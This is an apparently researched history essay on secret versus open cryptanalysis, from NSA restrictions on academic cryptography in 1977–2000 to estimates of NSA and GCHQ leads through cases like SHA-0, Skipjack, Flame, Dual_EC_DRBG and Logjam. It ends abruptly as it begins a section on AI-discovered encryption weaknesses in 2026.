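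The American lead in stealth continued after the publication of the theory, the leaks to the trade press, the official announcement and the photographs. It lasted because it depended on test ranges, computer programs, materials, factory skills and engineers who had spent years learning how to use them, and a rival had to develop all of these itself. Secrecy probably lengthened the lead somewhat by hiding which shapes and materials worked, but it cannot have been the main cause, since the lead continued for two decades after the F-117 went on display.

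Outsiders are also wrong about different things in the two cases. Before 1990, academic cryptographers did not know that differential cryptanalysis existed. People who followed stealth in the 1980s knew that it was possible, who was building it and roughly how many aircraft there were, partly because a project that needs an airfield and thousands of workers is hard to hide. They were wrong about how far the work had progressed and how well the aircraft performed. The astronomers in Seattle, who had known the principle behind guide stars since 1985, made a similar mistake about them.

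## Official attempts to slow open cryptography, 1977–2000

By 1977 academics had published the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which the NSA still treated as classified. Over the next 23 years the US government tried to slow the field, first by restricting research and publication, then mainly by restricting exports.

The NSA had already missed one chance to intervene. It had reviewed the grant application behind Ronald Rivest's work on RSA, but the application was worded so generally that the agency "did not spot the threat" and returned it without comment, according to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a once top-secret NSA history (Johnson, 1998). *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

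### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published much of the new research and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that articles on encryption fell under arms export regulations, so the institute and its authors might face prosecution. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA.

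Martin Hellman was due to present work there with two Stanford students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, and asked the university's lawyer for advice. The lawyer thought publishing was legal and said Stanford would defend Hellman in court, but that Hellman would have to serve any jail sentence himself. He also advised against letting the students speak, because the university would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. On October 10 the students stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers, and the government took no action.

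The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that Meyer had acted on his own in sending the letter. Johnson agrees but adds that Meyer had been pushing the same idea inside the agency, where it was one of several that officials were considering.

In May 1978 the Justice Department sent the president's science adviser an opinion on whether export rules could constitutionally restrict private research in cryptography. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) reports that the department's lawyers had found little guidance in earlier court decisions. The department never published the opinion, and it became public only when a House subcommittee put it on the record in 1980.

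### Secrecy orders on inventors

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government a clearer power, though only over people who applied for patents. For a private invention, it works as follows:

1. Patent examiners with security clearances compare each application with lists of sensitive subjects that the defense agencies have supplied.
2. They show any likely match to the agencies.
3. If an agency's head believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. It has no power to challenge that opinion.
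4. The office withholds the patent. An inventor who discloses the invention risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order lasts for a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely.

In fiscal year 1979 the U.S. patent office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to government agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of these orders, 200 covered applications that already carried classification markings when they arrived, mostly from the government and its contractors, and 43 covered unmarked applications. Inventors could claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, and no court had reviewed whether an order was justified. Thousands of orders are usually in force at once. The Federation of American Scientists reports 5,520 in September 2014, of which 97 were new that year.

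In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a cipher device. The order did not explain why the device was dangerous, how long the secrecy would last or how to appeal. Davida could hardly have obeyed it in full, because he had described the work in a technical report that the department's secretary may have sent to anyone who asked, and several students were waiting in his office when he first heard about the order by telephone. The university protested, newspapers covered the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June. Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become director of the NSA the previous summer, called the order a bureaucratic error. He said that the material was already in print and that a middle manager had made the decision with nobody in a position to overrule him.

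Carl Nicolai and his colleagues in Seattle applied for a patent on a cheap scrambler for telephone and radio conversations. According to an NSA account quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), neither the agency's research directorate nor its communications security directorate thought the device should be secret. One senior official pointed out that many unclassified products already used the same technique, so it was too late "to try to close the door". Inman personally chose to "err on the side of national security" anyway and requested a secrecy order. The Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978, after Nicolai had accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the inventors got their patent in February 1980. Inman later said the affair had been good advertising for the inventors, since customers could conclude that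 anything the NSA wanted to restrict must be worth buying.

### Research grants

Many academic cryptographers relied on the National Science Foundation (NSF) for funding. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the foundation, and one of them then wrote to thank it for agreeing to cooperate in considering "the security implications of grant applications". John Pasta, the NSF official they had met, told his superiors that he had agreed only to let the NSA comment on proposals in its field. Applicants could ask for copies of the comments. The Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had not pressed the foundation to refuse grants, and in January 1979 Inman dismissed the charge as baseless.

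In August 1980, however, an NSF official telephoned Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, and told him the foundation would not fund parts of his latest proposal. The official would say only that it was an "interagency matter". The next day Inman called and offered NSA funding for the research instead. Adleman didn't want the money, because he was afraid the agency might classify his results.

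Inman told *Science* that the agency simply wanted to start its own grants program. But Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that Inman gave a different reason in his letters to the foundation. He wrote that the NSA had decided the probable results of Adleman's and Rivest's proposals would seriously harm national security if openly published. That judgment went well beyond commenting on technical merit, which Inman had said was the agency's only role.

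The foundation approved Adleman's grant that December on the condition that he give officials up to 60 days to review any results that might need classifying before he released them. MIT objected to the same condition for Rivest, and he got his grant in September 1981 after MIT and the foundation agreed on different wording. The delay may not have hurt him much, since he had mistakenly applied a year early.

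### Inman's case for restraint

Inman asked senior NSA officials what to do about open cryptography, and they gave him three options: do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation. The division G Group favored doing nothing, because a public argument might alert foreign governments to the weaknesses of their ciphers and lead them to buy better ones. Inman tried Congress first. His lawyers drafted a law that would have let a new board restrict sensitive information on cryptology for up to five years, with prison sentences for violators. Johnson describes the draft as "basically dead on arrival", because both Congress and the White House wanted fewer controls on trade.

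In January 1979 Inman gave what Johnson calls the first public speech by an NSA director. He argued that academics might rediscover the agency's methods of breaking ciphers, and that foreign governments would then improve their ciphers. Academics might also publish principles on which secret American equipment relied. According to Wallerstein, this worried the agency because a single paper could shorten the life of a very expensive system. Some of the equipment dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing new codes and machines to last through 2030.

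Inman wanted any restrictions to cover only a small core of critical information. The government would have to prove its case to a court and compensate anyone who lost money. These safeguards would have been much stronger than those inventors had under the Invention Secrecy Act. But the NSA could not easily define the core without revealing it. Hellman had already asked NSA staff which areas of research he should avoid, and they had refused to tell him.

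Hellman argued that computers had created a commercial need for encryption that had not existed in the 1940s, and that weak commercial encryption was a threat to national security. Inman had not foreseen the commercial need. He later recalled that, apart from governments, the only early buyers of encryption he knew of were drug dealers, and he went to California partly to find out why young researchers were so interested in it.

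In 1980 the American Council on Education used NSF money to form the nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group. The group considered compulsory review of papers but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not tell how much secrecy was necessary. Instead it recommended that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or a delay. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors were free to ignore both the agency's requests and the committee's advice.

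Hellman voted for the plan, according to Johnson. Davida was the group's only dissenter. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge of real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory. He also thought electronic spying on private companies was the greater danger to the country.

The review scheme remained voluntary. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, a large number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. The agency still worried that someone would publish a "blockbuster" before it could react. The scheme lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it collapsed because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

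### The order on Shamir's identity proof

In 1986 Adi Shamir, Amos Fiat and Uriel Feige, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, applied for an American patent on a *zero-knowledge* proof of identity, which lets someone prove they know a secret without revealing anything about it. In a simplified version, the owner of an identity card has a secret number *s*. Everyone knows *n* and *v*, where *n* is the product of two large primes and *v* = *s*² mod *n*.

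1. The owner picks a random number *r* and sends x = r² mod n.
2. The checker asks for either *r* or the product *rs*, choosing at random.
3. The owner sends it, and the checker squares it. The square of *r* must equal *x*, and the square of *rs* must equal *xv*, both modulo *n*.

With n = 35, s = 3 and r = 4, the public number *v* is 9 and the owner sends x = 16. If the checker asks for *rs*, the owner sends 12. 12² and 16 × 9 both equal 144, so the answer passes.

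An impostor can choose *x* so that he can answer one of the two questions, but not both, because anyone who could answer both could divide *rs* by *r* to get *s*. So he fails half the time, and his chance of surviving 20 rounds is about one in a million. The checker learns nothing about *s*, because he only sees it multiplied by a new random number each time. The full method uses several secret numbers at once. Landau (1988) wrote in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that it was about a hundred times faster than methods based on RSA, which made it practical for cards with small chips.

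On January 6, 1987, at the request of the US Army, the Patent Office ordered the inventors to keep the method secret. They had already presented it at two large conferences in California and at universities in three parts of the world. The order required them to warn every American they had told about it and to report every foreigner they had told. Shamir wrote to the organizers of another conference that they would have to destroy their copies of his paper.

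Researchers at Bell Labs telephoned influential people, and a *New York Times* reporter prepared a front-page story. According to *Moths to the Flame*, the NSA then stepped in, and the government withdrew the order within two days. The official reason was that the inventors were not Americans. Landau could say only that the NSA appeared to have helped, but Johnson later confirmed that the agency had helped lift a secrecy order on Shamir and that Shamir had thanked it. Nine years after the orders on Davida and Nicolai, the NSA helped undo a similar mistake by another part of the Defense Department.

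### Export controls and the Clipper chip

The government had more success with products. American law treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate license for each foreign sale and had to name the final customer. Approval could take weeks or months. Officials could refuse a license even if the buyer could easily get the same product elsewhere.

Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain how these rules also weakened encryption inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Selling a strong version at home and a weak one abroad was expensive. The two versions also had to work together, and foreign customers would notice that theirs was weaker. Many companies therefore built only the version they could export.

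In 1992 the government agreed to approve exports quickly if the product used keys of no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. The same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years for the 56-bit keys of DES. Even 40-bit encryption would have caused problems for the NSA if enough people had used it, because the agency's interception equipment had only a fraction of a second to select messages for recording and could not select encrypted ones by their contents.

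In 1993 the government proposed replacing DES with the Clipper chip, which had an 80-bit key. The government would keep a copy of each chip's built-in key so that the authorities could read what the chip encrypted. For anyone else, trying every key would take about 17 million times as much work as for DES. The government adopted the chip as a standard, but few others adopted it.

Software was harder to control. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated him for more than a year and then dropped the case without explanation. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not try to stop it.

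In 1996 the government moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department to the more trade-minded Commerce Department, but industry was not satisfied. "We're going to be exporting jobs, not cryptography," the president of RSA's company said in Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997). By the late 1990s even the NSA supported looser rules, according to *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). On January 14, 2000, the Commerce Department issued rules that let companies export most commercial products with strong encryption after a technical review.

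### How much the measures delayed

There is little sign that the government delayed discovery. The results it tried to restrict were mostly in circulation already, and the best-known secrecy orders lasted six months or less. But these cases are well known because the people involved protested, and an inventor who quietly obeyed an order would have left no public trace. Inman also got the Office of Naval Research to promise to coordinate its cryptography grants with the NSA, and a funding agency often doesn't have to explain a refusal. The Senate committee thought the uncertainty alone was bad for creative research. Some students may have chosen other subjects, though nobody has counted them, and the field grew quickly anyway.

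The evidence of delay is much stronger for products. Diffie and Landau call export control "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of cryptography at home and abroad. Diffie had fought the government over this for decades, but the mechanism they describe is convincing, at least for the 1990s, when companies did sell software with 40-bit keys. The length of the delay is less clear. Diffie and Landau also blame the difficulty of building encryption into communication systems and the high initial cost. Inman said good systems became available but few people outside governments wanted them. Foreign companies filled some of the gap, and Johnson cites a March 1994 study that counted 1,952 products distributed in 33 countries.

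The NSA also influenced standards, with mixed results. It pressed IBM for a shorter DES key and, according to Johnson, wanted 48 bits. Johnson also writes that some officials hoped a single dominant cipher would drive out competitors, leaving the agency with fewer ciphers to worry about. DES did become dominant, but when the NSA proposed a more sophisticated replacement in 1987, the banks had already spent too much on DES to want one.

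Inman eventually changed his mind about the effort. When Corrigan-Gibbs asked whether he would make the same decisions again, he replied that he would now be more interested in how quickly researchers could make good encryption available. He cited the theft of parts of the design of the F-35, an American stealth fighter, as an example of the harm that weak security outside the government could do.

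## How far ahead the agencies remained, 1993–2015

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for so long partly because few outsiders were looking for it. By the early 1990s, cryptography had a large open research community with its own journals and conferences, so the agencies could no longer count on few outsiders doing such research. Over the next two decades, outsiders had several chances to compare their knowledge with that of the NSA and GCHQ. Most of the leads they could measure were no more than three or four years.

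### The flaw in SHA-0

A *hash function* condenses a message of any length into a short string of bits, called its digest. Digital signature systems usually sign the digest because that is quicker than signing the whole message. This is safe only while nobody can find a *collision*, meaning two messages with the same digest, because a signature on one would also be valid for the other. For a 160-bit digest, an attacker who tries random messages needs about 2^80 before two have the same digest.

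In May 1993 NIST adopted a 160-bit hash function that the NSA had designed, now known as SHA-0. Eleven months later, NIST announced that NSA researchers had found a "minor flaw" in it. NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) gave the correction that July but did not explain the flaw. SHA-0 takes 16 words of the message, each 32 bits long, and stretches them to 80 words with the rule

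W(t) = W(t − 3) ⊕ W(t − 8) ⊕ W(t − 14) ⊕ W(t − 16)

The corrected function, SHA-1, also rotates each new word by one bit. It took effect in October 1995.

The first widely published attack came in 1998 from Chabaud and Joux, in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*. They worked at a French military electronics center, but they published their results. Their method is related to differential cryptanalysis:

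1. The attacker changes one bit in one of the 80 words. This disturbs one of the five registers that SHA-0 keeps updating, and over the next five steps the disturbance would pass through the other four.
2. He changes one bit in each of the next five words to cancel the disturbance as it moves. If this works, both messages are back in the same state after six steps. It works only some of the time, because parts of SHA-0 are not linear.
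3. He combines many of these six-step episodes into a pattern that covers the whole function. The first 16 words determine the other 64, so he cannot place the episodes freely. Their starting points must obey the stretching rule too.

Without the rotation, the stretching rule never moves a bit to a different position within its word. Each of the 32 positions therefore expands separately and in the same way, so an attacker can check all 65,536 possible patterns for one position. Chabaud and Joux found 128 that met the basic conditions, and the best usable one gave a collision in about 2^61 steps, half a million times fewer than 2^80. The rotation in SHA-1 mixes the positions, and against SHA-1 their method was no better than trying random messages.

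The Chinese mathematician Xiaoyun Wang had found the same pattern by algebra in 1997, according to *Efficient Collision Search Attacks on SHA-0* by Wang, Yu and Yin. Counting from NIST's announcement, the NSA knew of the flaw about three years before Wang's discovery and four years before the French one. Its lead could have been up to a year longer, since it presumably found the flaw after NIST adopted the function. The NSA has not confirmed that it found the same attack, but it probably did, because its correction blocks this one so neatly. The correction also showed outsiders which line of the design was wrong, and they might have taken longer without that large hint.

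In 2004 Joux produced the first actual collision in SHA-0, using about 80,000 hours of computer time. Wang and colleagues then cut the work to below 2^39 steps with new techniques that were also effective against SHA-1. The NSA does not seem to have foreseen these techniques. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 180–1, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (1995) noted that defense authorities would allow SHA-1 for signing some classified data. If the NSA had already known how to attack SHA-1, this would have put its own government's secrets at risk. The risk would have been small while the attacks took too much computation to carry out, so this is only moderate evidence that the NSA didn't know.

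### Skipjack

Skipjack, the block cipher inside the Clipper chip, had an 80-bit key and 32 rounds, and the NSA kept its design secret. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts examine it in 1993. One was Walter Tuchman, who had led the development of DES at IBM.

*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) found "no significant risk" that anyone could break the NSA's SKIPJACK cipher by a shortcut. The reviewers had only a few weeks, so they mostly examined how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. The NSA told them that the initial design dated from 1987, that its building blocks went back more than forty years, and that dozens of NSA analysts had tried to break it, many for at least a year. The reviewers accepted that publishing the cipher would not weaken it. The NSA wanted secrecy because publication would reveal techniques it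 also used to protect classified data, and would let manufacturers build compatible devices without the government's access to the keys.

The NSA published Skipjack on June 24, 1998. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, attributed this to a shortage of equipment. A new Defense Department messaging system worked only with the Fortezza card, which contained Skipjack. The NSA could not get enough cards and readers installed, so it had to put the cipher into ordinary software, where anyone could have extracted it.

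Skipjack was the first NSA cipher that academics had been able to study. Eli Biham's group found an attack on 16 of its 32 rounds in several hours and published it the next day in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998). By 1999 they could attack 31 rounds, using a method explained in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005). An *impossible differential* is a difference that can never occur, so the attacker can rule out any guessed key that produces it. Ordinary differential cryptanalysis looks instead for differences that occur unusually often.

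Skipjack has an impossible differential that covers 24 rounds. The cipher handles each block as four words. If two messages differ only in the second word, their fourth words must be identical after 12 rounds. But if the outputs after 24 rounds differ only in the first word, working backward 12 rounds shows that the fourth words must differ at that same point. Both cannot be true, so no pair of messages can start and finish that way.

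The 31-round attack took about 2^78 steps, a quarter of the work of trying every key, and more than two billion gigabytes of memory, so it was a break only in the academic sense. It did not work on the full 32-round cipher. Jerry Leichter, a software engineer, noted in *cryptography Digest, Vol 16, Issue 11* (2014) that nobody had published a significant attack on all 32 rounds in more than 15 years.

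Cryptographers disagreed about what this narrow margin meant. The NSA might have stopped at 32 rounds because it knew exactly what the best attacks could do and that 32 was just enough. In that case, it may have known about impossible differentials in 1987, twelve years before Biham's group presented its attack. But Knudsen, Robshaw and Wagner (1999), in *Truncated Differentials and Skipjack*, noted that the 1993 reviewers had said the NSA removed even properties that might merely hint at a weakness. Knudsen and colleagues found several such properties still in the cipher, including the same 24-round pattern. Skipjack was also so sensitive to small changes that, with three of its 320 ⊕ operations removed, Biham's group could break it on a personal computer in seconds.

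These findings make it less likely that the NSA tuned the cipher against this attack, because analysts who knew about the pattern would probably have wanted more than one spare round. Skipjack therefore doesn't establish that the NSA knew more than outside cryptographers, although it shows that the agency could design a sound cipher in 1987. Schneier added that Skipjack may not have contained the agency's best ideas, since the NSA was putting it into equipment that outsiders could obtain.

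### Blaze's question

In *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, posted to a cryptographers' mailing list in May 2008, Matt Blaze wondered whether the NSA was just a strong group slightly ahead of everyone else or a "crypto-mathematical superpower" that could break every public cipher. He thought the resistance of DES and Skipjack to later attacks suggested that the agency had very advanced tools, but the mistake in SHA-0 and weaknesses in the Clipper system suggested that its tools were not much better than anyone else's.

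He had also found new evidence in an internal NSA paper from the winter of 1989, which the agency had just released with many passages removed. The paper presented an imaginary debate over whether to share codebreaking technology with other countries. Both sides accepted that public expertise was growing quickly. The side that opposed sharing relied on the long delay between the publication of a good method and its use in actual products, rather than on the NSA's superior mathematics, an advantage it seemed to think was shrinking.

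In *Re* (2008), Leichter replied that he recalled a specialist in algebraic geometry leaving academia for the NSA around 1975, when the subject seemed to have no practical use. Ten years later, open researchers proposed building public-key systems from elliptic curves, which belong to that subject. This could mean that the NSA was about ten years ahead. But Syreeni (2008), in *Re*, objected that algebraic geometry had an obvious use even in 1975, because it deals with systems of polynomial equations, and a mathematician can write a cipher as one. Hiring one expert is weak evidence for a particular discovery. Ian Farquhar, of the security company RSA, reported an even larger claim in *FW* (2008). He wrote that an Australian official believed Gustavus Simmons, the nuclear weapons expert, had said publicly that the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis by about 1965. The official did not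 vouch for the date, and Farquhar had searched for the statement and found no trace of it.

Two years later, Brian Snow, a former technical director of the NSA, said that the agency was still ahead "but not by much — a handful of years", according to IT World Canada's *Former NSA tech chief*. He said that its cryptographers had been losing ground for 20 years. Pickens's *NSA Still Ahead In Crypto, But Not By Much* reports that he also called the gap in the 1980s huge. Snow had no obvious reason to play down his old employer's ability, except perhaps to make its targets less careful, and his estimate fits the SHA-0 case well.

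The NSA and the academics did not always work on the same problems, however. An NSA cryptographer attended Eurocrypt 1992 and reviewed the talks for an internal newsletter, which the agency later declassified. Aaronson quotes much of the review in *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers?* The reviewer found almost nothing to interest the agency, which he called good news, and made fun of the "philosophers" who worked on zero-knowledge proofs and similar theory. Three founders of that theory later won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. A knowledge lead can only be measured on questions that both sides are studying, and the academics had no rival in this theory.

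The review also covers MD5, a hash function designed by Ronald Rivest. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, commented under Aaronson's post that the NSA should have been far ahead of academics on hash functions, because it probably had many more people studying them. Yet the reviewer did not seem to know about the attacks on MD5 that outsiders would find within a few years. He was only one employee, and his colleagues may have known more.

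### Flame

In 2004 Wang announced collisions for MD5. Her two messages had the same beginning, which limited what a forger could do with them. A *chosen-prefix* collision is more dangerous because the attacker chooses two different beginnings, then adds data to give both messages the same digest. He can get an authority to sign a harmless document, then attach the signature to a harmful one. In 2008 Marc Stevens, a cryptographer in Amsterdam, and his colleagues used this method to defeat the security of encrypted websites.

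In May 2012 researchers found an espionage program called Flame on computers in the Middle East. *Reconstructing the Cryptanalytic Attack behind the Flame Malware* (Fillinger, 2013) explains that once Flame was on one computer in a local network, it could spread to the others by posing as a Microsoft security update. Windows accepted the update because its signature looked valid. Stevens, a researcher at the institute CWI, analyzed the signature with software he had written to detect traces of a collision attack. He first assumed that the attackers had copied his own method, published in June 2009, but CWI (2012) announced that they had used a "completely new variant".

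Both methods follow the same plan. The two beginnings leave the hash function in different internal states. The attacker first searches by trial and error for extra bits that bring the difference into a manageable form, then adds a series of specially built blocks that each cancel part of what remains, until the states match. Flame's four blocks were new: they followed a different family of difference patterns from the published ones and removed the remaining difference by a different procedure. Fillinger and Stevens (2016), in *Reverse-Engineering of the Cryptanalytic Attack Used in the Flame Super-Malware*, reconstructed much of this from the forged signature.

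The variant required expert cryptanalysts, but it did not give Flame's makers an ability that the open field lacked. Stevens had published a chosen-prefix attack three years before anyone found Flame. Flame's makers may have had theirs earlier, but nobody outside knows when they developed it, so any lead in knowledge can't be measured. Their identity is also uncertain, though most experts suspected a government. Alex Sotirov, who had worked with Stevens on the 2008 attack, asked in his slides, *Analyzing the MD5 Collision in Flame*, whether they had a much faster algorithm or just more computers.

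Blaze was surprised that Flame contained any new cryptanalysis. In a tweet that Network Computing quoted, he wrote that he would expect intelligence agencies to be very reluctant to risk exposing a new technique by putting it into malware. If Flame's makers shared that reluctance, they must have considered the variant expendable, and they may have held back better methods.

### The Snowden documents and Dual_EC_DRBG

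In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents, including a secret budget in which the Director of National Intelligence wrote of investing in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities". A journalist asked Scott Aaronson, then at MIT, what these might be. In *NSA*, a blog post from that September, Aaronson put the probability at about 99 percent that they were attacks exploiting mistakes in how people build and use encryption. He put the probability of a big secret advance in mathematics, such as a much faster way to factor large numbers, at about 1 percent. He would have made that second estimate even lower if Joux had not recently made an unexpected advance on a related problem.

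A *New York Times* report based on the documents then described how the NSA got around encryption. The agency obtained data from internet companies by agreement or court order, stole keys, altered software and hardware, and took messages from computers before encryption or after decryption. It still could not get past some encryption. Much traffic was not encrypted at all. Cryptography Engineering's *The network is hostile* recalls that even in 2014 services such as Yahoo Mail routinely sent some data unencrypted, and technology companies did the same on the links between their data centers. The delay between theory and practice that the NSA's 1989 paper had relied on still existed 25 years later.

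The agency also tried to weaken standards. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator of the random numbers from which computers make keys. The NSA wrote it and NIST adopted it in 2006. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but finding the number afterwards is extremely hard. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and works as follows:

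1. It computes sQ and puts out most of the bits of one coordinate as its random number.
2. It computes sP and uses a coordinate of that point as the next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = dQ. From one output, they can try the 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits and recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by *d* gives dsQ = sP, and therefore the next secret number. They can then predict everything the generator produces, including keys, which nobody else can do without finding *d*.

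Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described this possibility in 2007, a year after the standard came out, but they could not show that the NSA actually knew *d*. According to the *Times*, the leaked memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. It had privately called getting the standard accepted "a challenge in finesse". The concealment therefore lasted about seven years, though cryptographers had strong grounds for suspicion during the last six.

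Aaronson argued that an agency able to break strong encryption would not need back doors. This is a good argument against a complete break, but he soon decided that he had overstated it. If the NSA could factor, say, ten large RSA keys a year at great expense, it would still want cheap back doors for everything else. In *The NSA is "Not Made of Magic"*, Schneier similarly argued that an agency with that much money and two ways to get the same data will use both. A commenter on Aaronson's post added that the NSA would reserve a real mathematical breakthrough for its most valuable targets and would not put it into slides for junior analysts, the kind of document that had leaked.

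### Logjam

Two years later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues published an explanation for the budget line that required no secret mathematics. Their paper, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), is better known as Logjam, after one of the attacks it describes.

An eavesdropper on a Diffie–Hellman exchange has to recover one of the two secret exponents. The best method known has a very long first stage, which depends only on the prime the two sides use, and a short second stage. An eavesdropper who completes the first stage once can break each later exchange that uses the same prime with little extra work. Millions of servers used the same few primes because software designers had copied them from standards and thought sharing them was harmless.

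For one 512-bit prime, the first stage took the researchers about a week, after which they could break an individual exchange in about a minute. For the 1024-bit primes then in common use, they estimated that a government could spend a few hundred million dollars on a machine that would break one prime a year. Breaking a single prime would allow eavesdropping on traffic to 18 percent of the million most popular secure websites. Breaking another would expose about two-thirds of the servers for virtual private networks, which companies use to link their offices.

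The researchers also reread the leaked documents on how the NSA decrypted private networks and found them consistent with such a break. This remains a conjecture, because the agency could have obtained keys in other ways, such as breaking into the equipment. If it is right, the NSA had no lead in knowledge, since the method had already been published. The agency would have been ahead in money and in its willingness to spend it on one calculation. Most users were behind the published research, because few of the people who chose primes for software knew that the first stage could be reused.

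### Soliloquy

In October 2014, Peter Campbell, Michael Groves and Dan Shepherd of CESG, part of GCHQ, published *Soliloquy*, which described their own failure. They had devised the Soliloquy public-key system in 2007 and hoped it would resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and Diffie–Hellman.

It was based on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The private key is a small element *α* of a particular number system, and its multiples form the lattice. The public key describes the same lattice without revealing *α*. Between 2010 and 2013 the team worked out an attack:

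1. A quantum computer finds some element *g* with the same multiples as *α*. It is usually enormous and useless for decryption, but it equals *α* times a *unit*, which is an element that divides 1.
2. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication by a unit into the addition of a point from a second lattice.
3. In the number system they had chosen, that second lattice has an unusually convenient description. An ordinary computer can use it to find the unit, remove it and recover *α*.

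GCHQ abandoned the system. Open researchers were close behind on both the design and the attack. Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren published a very similar encryption scheme in 2010, three years after GCHQ devised its own. A few months before the GCHQ paper appeared, another group published a quantum algorithm for much of the first step of the attack, and within about a year others had proved that the last step works. GCHQ's lead on the attack was probably one or two years, but a more exact estimate is hard because some of the later work responded to its paper.

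### A closed gap or a hidden one

| Discovery | Closed field | Open field | Knowledge lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in SHA-0 | By April 1994 | 1997 or 1998 | 3 to 4 years |
| Impossible differentials in Skipjack | Possibly 1987 | 1998–1999 | None established, 12 years at most |
| Chosen-prefix collisions for MD5 | By 2012 (Flame) | By 2008 | None established |
| Back door in Dual_EC_DRBG | By 2006 | 2007 | At least 1 year |
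| Reusable first stage for Diffie–Hellman | Unknown | Already published | None |
| Soliloquy's design | 2007 | 2010 | 3 years |
| Quantum attack on Soliloquy | 2010–2013 | 2014–2015 | 1 to 2 years |

On one reading, the gap had nearly closed. None of the established leads from this period is longer than about four years, compared with 14 to 16 years for differential cryptanalysis. Snow and the NSA's 1989 paper describe the same trend from inside the agency. One would also expect the gap to narrow once thousands of people were publishing attacks on the same ciphers.

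On the other reading, only the smaller secrets have surfaced. The NSA revealed the flaw in SHA-0 because it had to repair a public standard, and it disclosed Skipjack because it could not install enough hardware. Flame's makers lost control of their program, and GCHQ gave away a system it no longer wanted. None of these events would have exposed a method that the agencies valued highly and used rarely. The Snowden documents were also limited to what one man could access.

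The first reading is more convincing for ciphers, hash functions and public-key systems. The agencies relied on some of the same methods as the public, so with a large hidden lead they would have seen that their own governments' data was at risk. The NSA replaced SHA-0 within about two years of finding the flaw, and GCHQ dropped Soliloquy, which suggests that they acted on such knowledge when they had it. But this argument applies only to methods the agencies trusted, not to foreign ciphers or to systems they were happy to see other people use.

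Blaze thought any large remaining lead was more likely to be outside cryptography. In his answer to Leichter (2008), he suggested that many of the NSA's mathematicians worked on signal processing, searching huge databases and similar problems. Papers from the 1970s hinted that the agency could already pick out and process Morse code automatically across wide bands of radio. Syreeni, who read the literature on signal processing, had never seen anything like it in print. Few outsiders had reason to work on such problems, so a lead there could last much longer.

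## Encryption weaknesses found by unreleased AI models, 2026

By 2026, AI companies as well as intelligence agencies had secret results in cryptanalysis. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in encryption now in use, reported them privately to the US government and withheld the details. Both companies have publicly confirmed this, and British officials have confirmed a discovery, but nobody has officially named the algorithms. Most of what outsiders know beyond that comes from unnamed sources or from cryptographers' guesses about why the NSA worded its advice as it did.

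### Published attacks on HAWK and AES

Anthropic published the first results on July 28. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company had found with its AI model Claude Mythos Preview.

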